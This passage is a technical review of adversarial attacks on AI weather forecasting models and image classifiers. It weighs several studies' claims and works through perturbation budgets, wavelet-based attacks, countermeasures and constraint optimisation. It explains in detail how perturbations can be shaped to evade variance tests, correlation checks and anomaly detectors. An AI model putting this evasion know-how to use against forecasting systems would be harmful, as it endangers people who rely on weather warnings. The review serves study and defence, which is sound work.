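The same arithmetic weakens the claim that the attack escapes detection even under ideal conditions. Imgrund and colleagues do not state their test's false-alarm rate, but it cannot be higher than 0.2%, because a test for raised variance flags altered states at least as often as clean ones. A cut-off of 4.4 would allow only about five false alarms per million tests. If the defender accepted a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on 5 million independent values would catch about 80% of the wind attacks.

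Neighbouring errors are correlated, though, so real data contain far fewer independent values. With 65,160 independent values, the test would catch about 9% of the wind attacks at the same false-alarm rate. The better argument against this test is therefore that, in practice, nobody knows the natural variance to within a fraction of a percent.

### Did the attack change under 0.1% of the measurements?

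According to the abstract, the perturbations "change less than 0.1 % of the measurements". That sounds like a limit on how many values are altered, much like channel sparsity. The threat model also limits the attacker to altering a small fraction of the values at each grid point.

The method has no mask or list of permitted variables, and its projection restricts only the mean and standard deviation. Almost every value has some influence on the forecast, so the method changes almost all of them. Across the two starting states, it alters more than 10 million numbers.

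The figure in the abstract probably comes from the noise increases of 0.05% to 0.08% that were enough to produce false extremes. Those percentages measure how much the noise grew, not how many values changed. The abstract could be right about the raw observations, since a few false readings can spread over many grid points during assimilation. But Imgrund and colleagues did not run the assimilation, so their experiments cannot show how many readings an attacker would have to falsify.

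### What a limit on standard deviation allows

A standard deviation is an average over the whole map, so the attacker can save up the budget for one variable and spend it in a few places. If a single point took all of it, that point could change by √65,160 ≈ 255 times ε. The table shows how the largest possible change shrinks as more points share the budget, with ε at 0.07σ_b:

| Points sharing the budget | Change at each, in units of ε | In background errors |
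|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 18 |
| 100 | 26 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 65,160 | 1 | 0.07 |

If the background error for temperature were 1 K, one grid point could be 18 K too warm without breaking the constraint. A comparison with neighbouring points would probably catch that. A change of 1.8 K at each of 100 points is harder to dismiss as an error or spot as an attack, but it still exceeds the background error, so it is not "well within" the noise.

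Imgrund and colleagues do not report the largest change at any point, so it is unclear how unevenly their attack distributes the changes. They are probably somewhat concentrated, because each attack targets one city two days ahead, and the weather there depends most on the air that will reach it by then. The update also keeps the relative sizes of the gradients, unlike the sign-based steps of projected gradient descent, so the most influential points receive the largest changes.

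The zero-mean condition does not prevent this, because an attacker can warm all of western Europe slightly and cool the rest of the world by a smaller amount to compensate. The background error also varies from place to place, while ε depends on its global average, so a change hidden by the noise in a stormy or poorly observed region could exceed the noise in a calm and well-observed one.

The chi-square test misses the same things. The assumptions that Imgrund and colleagues call the best case for the defender are the best case only if the defender ignores spatial pattern.

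A defender who suspected a particular pattern could test for it by multiplying the pattern by the errors on the map, point by point, and adding up the products. For one variable at the maximum budget, with independent errors of known size, the variance would rise by about 0.9 times its sampling uncertainty, which is easy to miss, while the match with the correct pattern would stand out by about 18 times its sampling uncertainty. The pattern is hard to guess, but since the model is public, a defender might start by running the attack on a suspicious forecast to see what perturbation would have produced it.

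### Would the attack work in practice?

Imgrund and colleagues defend their attack on the finished grid by arguing that its low budget is realistic for someone who controls one satellite. They also expect the gap between grid and observations to narrow as AI models take over data assimilation, because an attacker could then compute gradients directly with respect to the observations. They think corrections that a centre applies after the forecast would not help much, because these would start from a compromised forecast.

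Whether the budget is realistic depends on how wrong a satellite's readings would have to be to use it up. Suppose the starting state were a simple weighted average in which one satellite had 1% of the weight. To change the grid by 0.07 background errors, that satellite's readings would have to be off by about 7 background errors, and quality control might reject many of them. With ε at 0.0025, the readings would only have to be off by a quarter of a background error. This is a rough estimate, because real weights vary and a satellite counts for more where it has just passed over, but it suggests that the budget is less conservative than Imgrund and colleagues claim.

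The attacker also has to compute the perturbation before the two starting states exist. Imgrund and colleagues suggest using forecasts of those states from earlier data. Because the centre issues a new forecast every 12 hours, a false storm would vanish from the next one unless the attack continued. They think continuing the attack could even help the attacker, because each assimilated state carries over information from earlier ones, and many smaller changes spread over several days might be harder to detect. They did not test the use of forecasts or the longer attack.

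### Countermeasures

Imgrund and colleagues consider checking AI forecasts against a traditional physics-based model whenever the AI forecasts extreme weather. They reject this as insufficient because an attack that hid a storm from the forecast would never trigger the check. Disagreement between the models would also not prove an attack, since AI models sometimes predict extremes earlier and more accurately than traditional ones. A centre that ran both models every time would avoid the first problem. When they disagreed, it would still have to decide which forecast to believe, but it would know to investigate.

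Adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed inputs to make it resist them, has worked in other fields. Imgrund and colleagues expect it to require too much computation for weather models or to make their forecasts less accurate. They recommend that developers at least test new models against attacks like theirs. A more robust model would force the attacker to add more noise, which is easier to detect. In the example of the 1% rise, doubling the noise would quadruple the increase in variance, so a test would need only a sixteenth as many values to detect it.

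They also think detectors that look for violations of physical laws might help, because their attack does not require temperature, wind and pressure to stay consistent with one another. But natural measurement errors also break that consistency, and real extreme weather is unusual, so any such detector will raise false alarms.

Their last option is to use only trusted data sources, particularly for military and space operations. This would make forecasts less accurate, and someone could still compromise a trusted source without its operator noticing. They still recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models wherever centres cannot fully trust their sources, because they consider trust in the data essential.

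## Smooth changes or fine-grained ones

Arif and colleagues penalise roughness because a meteorologist would notice a hard edge or a spike. FABLE, an attack by Deng and colleagues, does nearly the opposite by making its largest changes in the finest detail of the data, where neighbouring values alternately rise and fall, while trying to preserve the broad pattern. Both groups want the altered data to look natural, but they disagree about what that requires.

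A series of four numbers is enough to show the problem. The two perturbations below are equally large by every norm:

| Perturbation | Result | Mean | Variance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 |

Which perturbation is better disguised depends on the statistic that the observer watches. Checking the average reveals only the even shift, checking the jumps between neighbours reveals only the zigzag, and checking the variance reveals neither.

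### The case for smooth changes

Most work on smooth perturbations comes from image classifiers. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) lists several ways to produce them. An attacker can build Laplacian smoothing into the attack, which pulls each changed pixel towards its neighbours. The attacker can also search only among low-frequency perturbations, which consist of slow waves across the picture. Keeping only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction cuts the number of values to search over by a factor of 64. A third method uses harmonic functions, whose value at each point equals the average of the values around it, so they have no isolated peaks. Han and colleagues (2020) applied smoothed perturbations to electrocardiograms, the voltage traces doctors use to examine the heart.

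Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Network Moments*, combine smoothness with sparsity in an attack that designs a distribution of Gaussian noise so that samples drawn from it fool the classifier. To avoid testing thousands of samples, they derive formulas for the mean and variance of a small network's output. The basic component is a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If its input is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

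For deeper networks, Alfadly and colleagues replace the layers before and after one ReLU with linear approximations. This works best for faint noise. On LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, the average error in the predicted mean rose from 0.3% to about 20% as the noise grew from 0.001 to 0.1, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

They tried the attacks on handwritten digits and on faces showing emotions, and called the results "perceptually feasible", meaning that the changes have a structure that makes sense to a human viewer. This goal is different from invisibility, because such a picture may be what Gilmer and colleagues call non-suspicious even though someone who had the original could probably tell the two apart.

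Another reason to use smooth perturbations in weather data is that they resemble errors in the estimated starting state. These errors are correlated between neighbouring grid points, so where the estimated temperature is too high, it is usually too high nearby as well. A perturbation that alternates from one grid point to the next lacks this pattern, even if it has the same variance.

### Sparsity and smoothness under one norm

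Attackers usually add smoothness or sparsity as a separate requirement. Duhme and colleagues asked how smooth or sparse an attack becomes just by choosing p in the ℓp budget.

The choice matters because p determines how the attacker divides the budget among pixels. Suppose the loss is roughly linear and no pixel has reached its limit. The best change to each pixel is then proportional to its gradient raised to the power 1/(p − 1). For three pixels with gradients of 4, 2 and 1, the changes are in these ratios:

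| p | Power | Ratio of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 : 2 : 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 16 : 4 : 1 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 256 : 16 : 1 |

As p approaches 1, nearly the whole budget goes to the pixel with the largest gradient.

Duhme and colleagues tested values of p from 1 to 2 on nine classifiers and four image datasets. They set the budget separately for each combination so that every attack cut the classifier's accuracy to a third of its normal level. This makes the comparison fairer, because a perturbation can always be made to look better by weakening the attack.

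Their two main measures of sparsity do not count changed pixels, since tiny changes are invisible anyway. One of them, the Hoyer measure, compares the ℓ1 and ℓ2 lengths of the perturbation:

(√N − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√N − 1)

Here N is the number of values. The measure is 0 if all changes are equally large and 1 if only one value changes. It is (2 − 7/5)/(2 − 1) = 0.6 for the perturbation (3, 0, −4, 0) and 0 for (2, 2, −2, 2). The other measure is the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality.

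They measured smoothness by blurring the perturbation and checking how much it changed, because blurring hardly affects something already smooth. They used a Gaussian blur and a filter that removes high frequencies. A third measure is the size of the error when predicting each pixel from the values and slopes at neighbouring pixels.

Smoothness rose with p and levelled off around 1.4. Sparsity peaked near 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise was therefore between 1.3 and 1.5. It was close to 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually somewhat higher for transformers. This suggests an attacker who wants both properties should avoid the usual choices of p = 1 and p = 2.

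The peak in sparsity is surprising, since the ratios above suggest that sparsity should keep increasing as p approaches 1. Duhme and colleagues attribute it mainly to their use of one algorithm for p = 1 and another for all larger values. But this cannot explain why sparsity was higher at 1.3 than at 1.1, since they used the same algorithm for both. Even when p was at or just above 1, where the norm favours sparse solutions, attacks on some transformers changed a large share of the pixels, and attacks on classifiers trained to resist perturbations changed almost the whole image.

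Part of the rise in smoothness may only reflect smaller perturbations, because the budgets differed with p and all three smoothness measures depend on size. Halving a perturbation also halves the amount by which blurring changes it, so it scores as smoother on all three measures even though its shape is the same. The sparsity measures do not depend on size. Duhme and colleagues also rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 before looking for the best p, so the optimum balances two relative scores. They report no test of whether people find these perturbations harder to see.

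### The objection to patches

Deng and colleagues object that confining a perturbation to a patch can create a discontinuity at the patch's edge and disturb the correlations between neighbouring values. They raise this objection against both Arif and colleagues and Imgrund and colleagues. The objection applies to the South American patch in WAAPO, whose smoothness penalty was too loose to rule out a hard edge, but not to the attack by Imgrund and colleagues, which changes values across the whole globe.

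The FABLE attack has three goals. The altered input should stay close to the original. The forecast should reach the attacker's values in the target area and stay the same elsewhere. The altered input should also keep the original's correlations across space and time. FABLE pursues these goals by separating coarse patterns from fine detail with a wavelet transform, which describes data through averages and differences at a given scale.

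The simplest version, the Haar transform, takes two neighbouring values a and b and replaces them with

L = (a + b)/√2 and H = (a − b)/√2

The low-frequency coefficient L measures the pair's overall level, and the high-frequency coefficient H measures the difference between the two values. For the values 5 and 3, L is 8/√2 ≈ 5.66 and H is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. The transform loses no information, because the original values can be recovered as (L + H)/√2 and (L − H)/√2.

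An attacker can now change one coefficient and leave the other alone. Adding √2 to L turns (5, 3) into (6, 4), which raises the level and leaves the difference unchanged. Adding √2 to H instead turns (5, 3) into (6, 2), which widens the difference and leaves the level unchanged. In the series 1, 2, 3, 4, the even shift changes only the L coefficients and the zigzag changes only the H coefficients.

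FABLE applies the transform along time, latitude and longitude in turn. This converts the eight values in each block of two time steps, two rows and two columns into eight coefficients, labelled from LLL to HHH. LLL records the block's average, and HHH records how strongly the values alternate in all three directions.

The scale of this detail depends on the grid. Deng and colleagues used ERA5 data on a 5.625-degree grid, where neighbouring points are about 625 km apart at the equator. A change that alternates from one point to the next on that grid is as wide as a weather system. On FourCastNet's usual grid, it would alternate about every 30 km.

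### FABLE's loss and weights

Let C be the wavelet coefficients of the original input X, C′ the altered coefficients, and X′ the input rebuilt from them. FABLE looks for the C′ that minimises

‖Y′ − g(X′)‖₂/√n + λ Σ ω_f ‖C_f − C′_f‖₂

with the condition that no value changes by more than ε. The first term measures how far the forecast g(X′) is from the desired forecast Y′, averaged over its n values. The second term penalises changes to the coefficients in each band f, where a band contains all coefficients with the same label. The weight ω_f is 0.8 for bands with one H, 0.5 for bands with two, and 0.2 for HHH. A change to the finest detail therefore costs a quarter as much as an equally large change to a band with one H.

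Deng and colleagues set the hard limit, ε, to 2.5 standard deviations, or about 53 K for ERA5 temperature, which is so large that it restricts almost nothing. The perturbation stays small mainly because of the penalty.

It is unclear whether FABLE perturbs the LLL band, which has no weight in the penalty. Deng and colleagues attribute FABLE's short running time to leaving this band unperturbed, which would preserve the average of every block, but their pseudocode updates all eight bands. If the attack did so, it could change the coarse pattern without penalty, and FABLE would do the reverse of what they intend.

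The weights were chosen by comparing five settings on North American temperatures. The setting that most favoured fine detail changed the inputs least and preserved correlations best, but it was worse at producing the desired forecast, so part of the gain may only reflect a weaker attack.

### Measuring spatial correlation

FABLE's main test of spatial realism is Moran's I, which measures whether nearby values tend to be on the same side of the average. For N values xᵢ with mean x̄, its usual form is

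I = (N/W) · Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Each weight wᵢⱼ sets how much a pair of places counts, and W is the sum of the weights. Deng and colleagues weight each pair by one divided by the distance between the two places, so near neighbours count most.

To calculate it by hand for 1, 2, 3, 4, give adjacent pairs a weight of 1, ignore the rest, and count each pair once. The deviations from the mean are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying neighbours gives 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75, which add up to 1.25, and the squared deviations add up to 5. Moran's I is therefore (4/3) × (1.25/5) ≈ 0.33. Here is the same calculation for three perturbations of equal size:

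| Perturbation | Result | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.33 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | −0.20 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | −1.00 |

The even shift does not affect Moran's I, because the formula subtracts the mean. The zigzag changes it from positive to negative. The last perturbation is also coarse, since it moves each pair as a unit, but it does the most damage because it cancels the upward trend. Coarse changes can thus be the safest or the most harmful, depending on how they line up with the data, so an attacker who avoids them all also gives up the safe ones.

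### Two theorems about fine changes

Deng and colleagues offer two theorems in support of fine-grained changes. Both concern a one-dimensional series split into pairs by the Haar transform.

Theorem 1 is about autocorrelation, the tendency of a series to resemble a shifted copy of itself. Here, the autocorrelation at a shift, or lag, of l steps is the sum of the products X(t)·X(t + l) over the standardised series. Suppose the magnitudes of the H coefficients add up to no more than those of the L coefficients, as is typical of smooth data, and the attacker can change each coefficient by at most a fixed amount. The theorem states that the worst change to the H coefficients disturbs the autocorrelations, summed over all lags, no more than the worst change to the L coefficients does.

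The proof works out an upper bound for each kind of change and finds that the bound for H is lower. It then treats these bounds as values that the attacker can actually reach, which it does not show. This gap matters, because the theorem is false as stated. A counterexample is the series −1, −5, 5, 1. The pairs have sums of −6 and 6 and differences of 4 and 4, so the condition holds. Let each coefficient change by up to √2, which moves each value by up to 1. The coarse perturbation −1, −1, 1, 1 gives −2, −6, 6, 2, and the fine perturbation 1, −1, 1, −1 gives 0, −6, 6, 0:

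| Lag | Original | After the coarse change | After the fine change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 80 | 72 |
| 1 | −15 | −12 | −36 |
| 2 | −10 | −24 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Total disturbance | | 48 | 52 |

A coarse change within the limit can disturb this series by at most 48, but the fine change disturbs it by 52. Dividing the series by its standard deviation would scale both totals equally. The theorem also fails if the series is standardised again after the attack, because the largest coarse disturbance is then about 0.42, and a fine change can reach 0.58.

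The inequality can still hold for smoother data. For example, if the series 1, 2, 3, 4 is centred on zero and every value moves by exactly 1, coarse changes disturb the autocorrelation by at most 26 and fine ones by at most 20. But the inequality compares worst cases, and an attacker trying to change a forecast has no reason to choose the perturbation that disturbs autocorrelation most.

Theorem 2 states that if the changes to the H coefficients have a smaller ℓ2 length than the changes to the L coefficients, the series with altered H coefficients is closer to the original than the series with altered L coefficients. The Haar transform preserves ℓ2 length, so the theorem largely restates its assumption. Deng and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that attackers generally change each coefficient in proportion to its size, which would make changes to fine detail small. But FABLE's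 weights are meant to allow larger changes to fine detail.

### What FABLE achieved

The case for FABLE therefore rests on the experiments. Deng and colleagues attacked CLCRN, which forecast daily temperature and precipitation over North America, and an adapted FourCastNet, which forecast temperature and incoming sunlight from ERA5. Each model took 12 time steps of a single variable and predicted the next 12, so these tests could not show whether an attack keeps different variables consistent. For temperature, the attacker aimed to raise or lower the forecast by 9 to 10 K at one place, with smaller changes at nearby times and, in ERA5, at neighbouring points.

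The strongest rival was ALA, which also uses the Adam optimiser but changes the input values directly. In each cell below, FABLE's result comes first and ALA's second, and lower is better:

| Data | Error in the target area | Error elsewhere | Average input change | Change in Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American temperature | 0.37 / 0.36 | 1.31 / 2.40 | 0.0140 / 0.0149 | 0.062 / 0.046 |
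| North American precipitation | 69.4 / 63.0 | 60.9 / 146.8 | 0.045 / 0.126 | 0.019 / 0.035 |
| ERA5 temperature | 3.05 / 0.63 | 21.6 / 14.5 | 0.0087 / 0.0207 | 0.0018 / 0.0019 |
| ERA5 sunlight | 3.87 / 1.52 | 34.1 / 40.4 | 0.0024 / 0.0050 | 0.0003 / 0.0004 |

On ERA5 temperature, FABLE changed input values by about 0.18 K on average, compared with 0.44 K for ALA, but its error in the target area was almost five times as large. The attack still mostly worked. Random noise left an error of 37.6 in the target area. If that area comprised nine grid points over 12 time steps, FABLE missed the desired values by only about 0.6 K on average.

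FABLE also disturbed the forecast outside the target area more than ALA did on this dataset, but less on the other three. Deng and colleagues nonetheless write that FABLE's errors there are consistently smaller.

The precipitation result is the weakest. FABLE came no closer to the desired rainfall than random noise did, with an error in the target area of 69.4 compared with 69.0 for noise. A small, realistic perturbation is little use to an attacker if it does not produce the false forecast. The other iterative attacks did only slightly better, with errors of 63 to 64.

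FABLE had the best Moran's I result on only one of the four datasets, ERA5 temperature, and by a tiny margin, although spatial realism was supposed to be its strength. ALA preserved spatial correlation better on North American temperatures. On sunlight, STPGD, which changes only the three-quarters of locations that most influence the loss, had the best results for both spatial and temporal correlation. FABLE did better on correlation over time, ranking first on three datasets. On ERA5 temperature, it disturbed this correlation by 0.029, compared with 0.074 for ALA.

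FABLE came first in 11 of 20 comparisons, more than any other method, but never on error inside the target area. An attacker using ALA could also have made smaller changes by stopping early or accepting a larger error. A fairer comparison would adjust the attacks until they had the same effect on the forecast, as Duhme and colleagues did with classifiers, and then compare the inputs.

### Is it the wavelets or the penalty?

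The rival attacks limit the largest change but have no penalty on the overall size of the perturbation, so FABLE's advantage may come from having a penalty at all. Deng and colleagues varied its strength, λ, on North American temperatures:

| λ | Error in the target area | Average input change | Change in Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.0301 | 0.146 |
| 0.000001 (used in the main tests) | 0.39 | 0.0135 | 0.064 |
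| 0.00001 | 0.46 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 0.0001 | 0.57 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 |
| 0.001 | 2.05 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |

Without the penalty, FABLE still operates on wavelet coefficients, but it changes the input about twice as much as ALA and disturbs Moran's I about three times as much, so the wavelets alone do not make the attack stealthier. With a penalty ten times as strong as the one in the main tests, the disturbance to Moran's I falls by 88% while the error in the target area rises by only 17%. FABLE can do much better than the main results suggest. ALA might too with a plain penalty on the size of its changes, but nobody has tested that here.

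Deng and colleagues attribute the trend to smoothness: a stronger penalty suppresses changes to fine detail, and the resulting smoother patterns preserve correlations better. This is close to the argument for smooth perturbations. A simpler explanation is that a stronger penalty makes all the changes smaller.

The type of wavelet made little difference. Three smoother alternatives to the Haar wavelet gave almost the same input changes and correlations, although errors outside the target area rose from 1.36 to between 1.67 and 1.84.

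### Did anomaly detectors notice?

Deng and colleagues ran three anomaly detectors on the ERA5 temperature inputs. One uses principal component analysis (PCA) to learn the main patterns in ordinary data and flags inputs that do not fit them. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags inputs that are easy to separate from the rest. Local Outlier Factor flags inputs that have fewer close neighbours than the inputs around them. All three used statistics of wavelet components, which reflect the fine detail that FABLE changes.

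The results consist of recall, the share of altered inputs that a detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged inputs that really were altered. Isolation Forest had a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.65 against FABLE. Out of 100 altered inputs, it therefore flagged 95. Those 95 made up 65% of all its alarms, so it raised about 146 alarms, of which 51 were false. The last column below averages the number of false alarms over all six attacks tested, because rounding in the published scores shifts it slightly from one attack to the next:

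| Detector | FABLE inputs caught | ALA inputs caught | Noisy inputs caught | False alarms per 100 altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 7% | 9% | 100% | 3 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 53% | 58% | 100% | 30 |
| Isolation Forest | 95% | 97% | 100% | 50 |

Deng and colleagues do not give the number of clean inputs, so it is unclear whether Isolation Forest flagged nearly everything. If there were half as many clean inputs as altered ones, it flagged practically all the clean ones and was useless. If the numbers were equal, it flagged half the clean inputs, which is better than guessing but still far too many for a forecasting centre. At that rate, a centre issuing two forecasts a day would average one false alarm a day. The full test set had 60 clean inputs and 3,000 altered ones, but they cannot have used that ratio, because it would allow only two false alarms per 100 altered inputs,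 far fewer than their results imply.

The same uncertainty affects Local Outlier Factor. With equal numbers of clean and FABLE inputs, it flagged 53% of FABLE's and 30% of the clean ones, so it could partly tell them apart. With half as many clean inputs, it flagged about 60% of the clean ones, a larger share than it flagged of FABLE's. PCA raised few false alarms but missed nearly every attack.

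Deng and colleagues conclude that FABLE is the hardest attack to detect. This was true for PCA and Local Outlier Factor, but Isolation Forest detected slightly fewer of STPGD's inputs (94%) than of FABLE's. The detection rates for FABLE and ALA also differ by only two to five percentage points, even though ALA's changes were more than twice as large. That difference in size could explain the whole gap, so these results do not show that fine-grained changes are harder to detect than smooth ones of the same strength.

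## How the constraints are built into the optimisation

There are four common ways to impose a constraint: fixed masks, projections, penalties and changes of variable. WAAPO uses a mask to reset forbidden values to zero after every update, and a penalty to discourage roughness. The attack by Imgrund and colleagues uses a projection, rescaling its perturbation to fit the budget. FABLE uses a change of variable, altering wavelet coefficients instead of temperatures. Some of these methods guarantee that the finished perturbation satisfies the constraint, while others, such as WAAPO's roughness penalty, only push it in that direction.

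### Fixed masks

The attacker can build the mask M into the perturbation by optimising an ordinary array p and adding

δ = M ⊙ p

to the input, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Whatever p contains, δ is exactly zero outside the mask. The gradient with respect to p is M ⊙ ∇L, so forbidden entries never receive an update either. A mask can enforce channel sparsity in the same way, with ones throughout the chosen channels and zeros in the others.

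This approach is weak because the attacker has to choose the mask before knowing which values matter most. Alfadly and colleagues picked 4% of the pixels of a handwritten digit at random and kept that selection fixed. To fool the classifier on a few such digits, they let the average noise at a chosen pixel reach 550, more than twice the range from black to white (255). When the attack could use every pixel, their limit was 30.

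### Projections

The simplest projection onto an allowed set is clipping. If a value z must lie between l and u, then

clip(z) = min(u, max(l, z))

leaves z alone inside the range and moves it to the nearer limit otherwise. To keep the altered input in range, the attacker clips x + δ and then subtracts x.

To change at most k values, the attacker keeps the k entries of the perturbation δ with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, (3, −1, 0.5, −4) becomes (3, 0, 0, −4). The result is the allowed perturbation nearest to δ because the discarded entries are the smallest in absolute value.

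Choosing whole channels requires a group norm, which first measures each channel and then combines the results. Suppose three channels have two values each:

| Channel | Changes | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 |
| B | (6, 0) | 6 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1.41 |

If the attacker may change only one channel, the projection keeps B, the longest, and sets A and C to zero. Keeping the two largest entries instead would select the 6 and the 4, which belong to different channels.

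Both projections guarantee that the perturbation stays within the limit, but they make the search harder because the allowed set is not convex. A point halfway between two allowed perturbations may not be allowed. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each change one value, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) changes two. Once the projection has set an entry to zero, that entry can return only if a single step makes it larger than one of the entries the projection kept. If each step is 0.1 and the kept entries are around 0.8, that will not happen. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) reports that PGD₀, an attack that projects this way after every step, is very likely to get trapped at a local maximum.

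An ℓ1 budget avoids this problem because it is convex, and attackers often use it as a substitute for counting the changed values. But it does not guarantee sparsity, as both Zhong and Liu and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) point out. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour pictures, has 3,072 values per picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 values from 0 to 1, or change all 3,072 by almost one step on the usual 255-step scale.

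### Penalties and Lagrange multipliers

Hinge penalties like WAAPO's have a simple general form. If r(δ) is a measure of roughness and τ is its limit, the attacker's problem becomes

minimise L(δ) + λ · max(0, r(δ) − τ)

How well this works depends on λ. Take a single value δ, a loss of (δ − 3)² and the constraint δ ≤ 1. The attacker would like δ to be 3, and the best allowed choice is 1. The table shows where the minimum lies with a hinge penalty, and with the square of the hinge:

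| λ | Hinge | Squared hinge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.995 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.02 |

The hinge enforces the limit exactly if λ is at least 4, because the loss falls at a rate of 4 at δ = 1. The squared hinge doesn't enforce it exactly for any λ, because its slope is zero at the limit. For a neural network, the required λ isn't known in advance and varies between inputs.

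The method of Lagrange multipliers adjusts λ during the attack. After each minimisation, the attacker updates it by

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (r(δ) − τ))

so λ grows while the perturbation breaks the limit and shrinks when there is room to spare. (The penalty term here is λ · (r(δ) − τ), without the hinge.) In the example, with η = 1 and λ starting at 0, λ goes through 2, 3 and 3.5 towards 4, while δ goes from 3 through 2, 1.5 and 1.25 towards 1. The final λ is also the price of the constraint: relaxing the limit from 1 to 1.01 would lower the loss by about 0.04.

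In this example δ approaches the limit from the forbidden side, so an attack that stops early breaks the constraint. The method may also not converge, because a neural network's loss is not convex. An attacker who must guarantee that the constraint holds has to finish by projecting δ onto the allowed region.

Penalties can encourage sparsity too. A penalty on the sum of the channels' ℓ2 lengths pushes each channel towards zero with the same force however short it gets, so weak channels shrink to exactly zero. A common way to apply this penalty is to multiply each channel by max(0, 1 − t/‖δ_c‖₂), where ‖δ_c‖₂ is the channel's length and t sets the strength. With t = 2, the three channels above shrink from lengths of 5, 6 and 1.41 to 3, 4 and 0. The attacker cannot tell beforehand how many channels will stay nonzero for a given t. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial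 Attacks* (2025) instead uses a smoothed version of the ℓ0 count, which can apply to single values, pixels or overlapping groups.

Alfadly and colleagues turn the problem around. They make the false label the constraint and minimise the traces it leaves:

minimise ‖μ‖₁ + TV(μ), subject to (score of the correct label) − (best other score) ≤ −γ

Here μ is the average of the added noise, TV is total variation, and a larger γ requires a more confident mistake. In this version the attack must succeed but the disguise is only encouraged, so a difficult picture ends up with more or rougher changes. In tests on 70 pictures of faces, ten for each of seven emotions, a targeted form succeeded 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the true emotion and the false one.

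### Changes of variable

The attacker can also describe the perturbation through a new variable w, chosen so that no value of w breaks the constraint. Carlini and Wagner did this for the range of a pixel:

x + δ = l + (u − l) · (tanh(w) + 1)/2

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x + δ always lies between l and u. The attacker can then use any optimiser, including Adam, without clipping.

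The drawback is that progress slows near the limits. For a pixel between 0 and 1, a small change in w moves the pixel half as far when w is 0, but only 0.005 times as far when w is 3 and the pixel is at 0.9975. A pixel that has drifted to the wrong end of its range can therefore take a long time to return.

For smoothness, the attacker can optimise w and blur it before adding it to the input:

δᵢ = ¼wᵢ₋₁ + ½wᵢ + ¼wᵢ₊₁

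The blur then removes the zigzag 1, −1, 1, −1 except at its two ends. If every entry of w lies between −c and c, neighbouring entries of δ differ by at most c, compared with 2c without the blur. But if w is unbounded, these differences can be arbitrarily large.

A change of basis works similarly if the attacker freezes some of the coefficients, for example by keeping only slow waves. The change alone does not restrict the attacker, who can still reach every possible perturbation in FABLE because its wavelet transform is reversible. Freezing the high-frequency Haar coefficients would not guarantee smoothness, because they depend only on the difference within each pair of values. The perturbation (1, 1, −1, −1) leaves them all at zero but drops by 2 between the pairs.

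### Why the order of operations matters

Attacks with several constraints usually enforce them one after another, and a later operation can undo an earlier one. For example, subtracting the mean, as in the attack by Imgrund and colleagues, would change every value outside a mask applied earlier.

The order of clipping and keeping the k largest entries affects the result, even though the two steps do not conflict in this way. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.5, the maximum is 1, and the attacker may change only one. The latest update would add 0.5 to the first and 0.4 to the second. Keeping the larger change and then clipping gives (0.1, 0). Clipping first gives (0.1, 0.4), and keeping the larger of those gives (0, 0.4). Both results satisfy the constraints, but the first uses the only permitted change on a pixel that is already almost at its maximum. Duhme and colleagues note that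 APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step sizes, leaves clipping until the end, while its successor for ℓ1 budgets takes the pixel range into account throughout.

Masks and smoothing do conflict. Take the perturbation (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), with only the middle two cells allowed to change. Blurring it with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ lets it leak into the cells on either side. Masking it again removes the leak but leaves a sharper edge:

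| Perturbation | Total variation | Sum of squared differences | Largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Blurred: (0, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0) | 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Masked again: (0, 0, 0.75, 0.75, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.75 |

Total variation is the same for an abrupt edge and a gradual rise of the same height, so limiting it does not by itself forbid abrupt edges. Squared differences favour gradual changes, because a rise of h in n equal steps adds only h²/n to their sum, compared with h² for a single jump. But on a large map, a limit on that sum still allows one big jump. Only a limit on the largest difference between neighbours rules that out.

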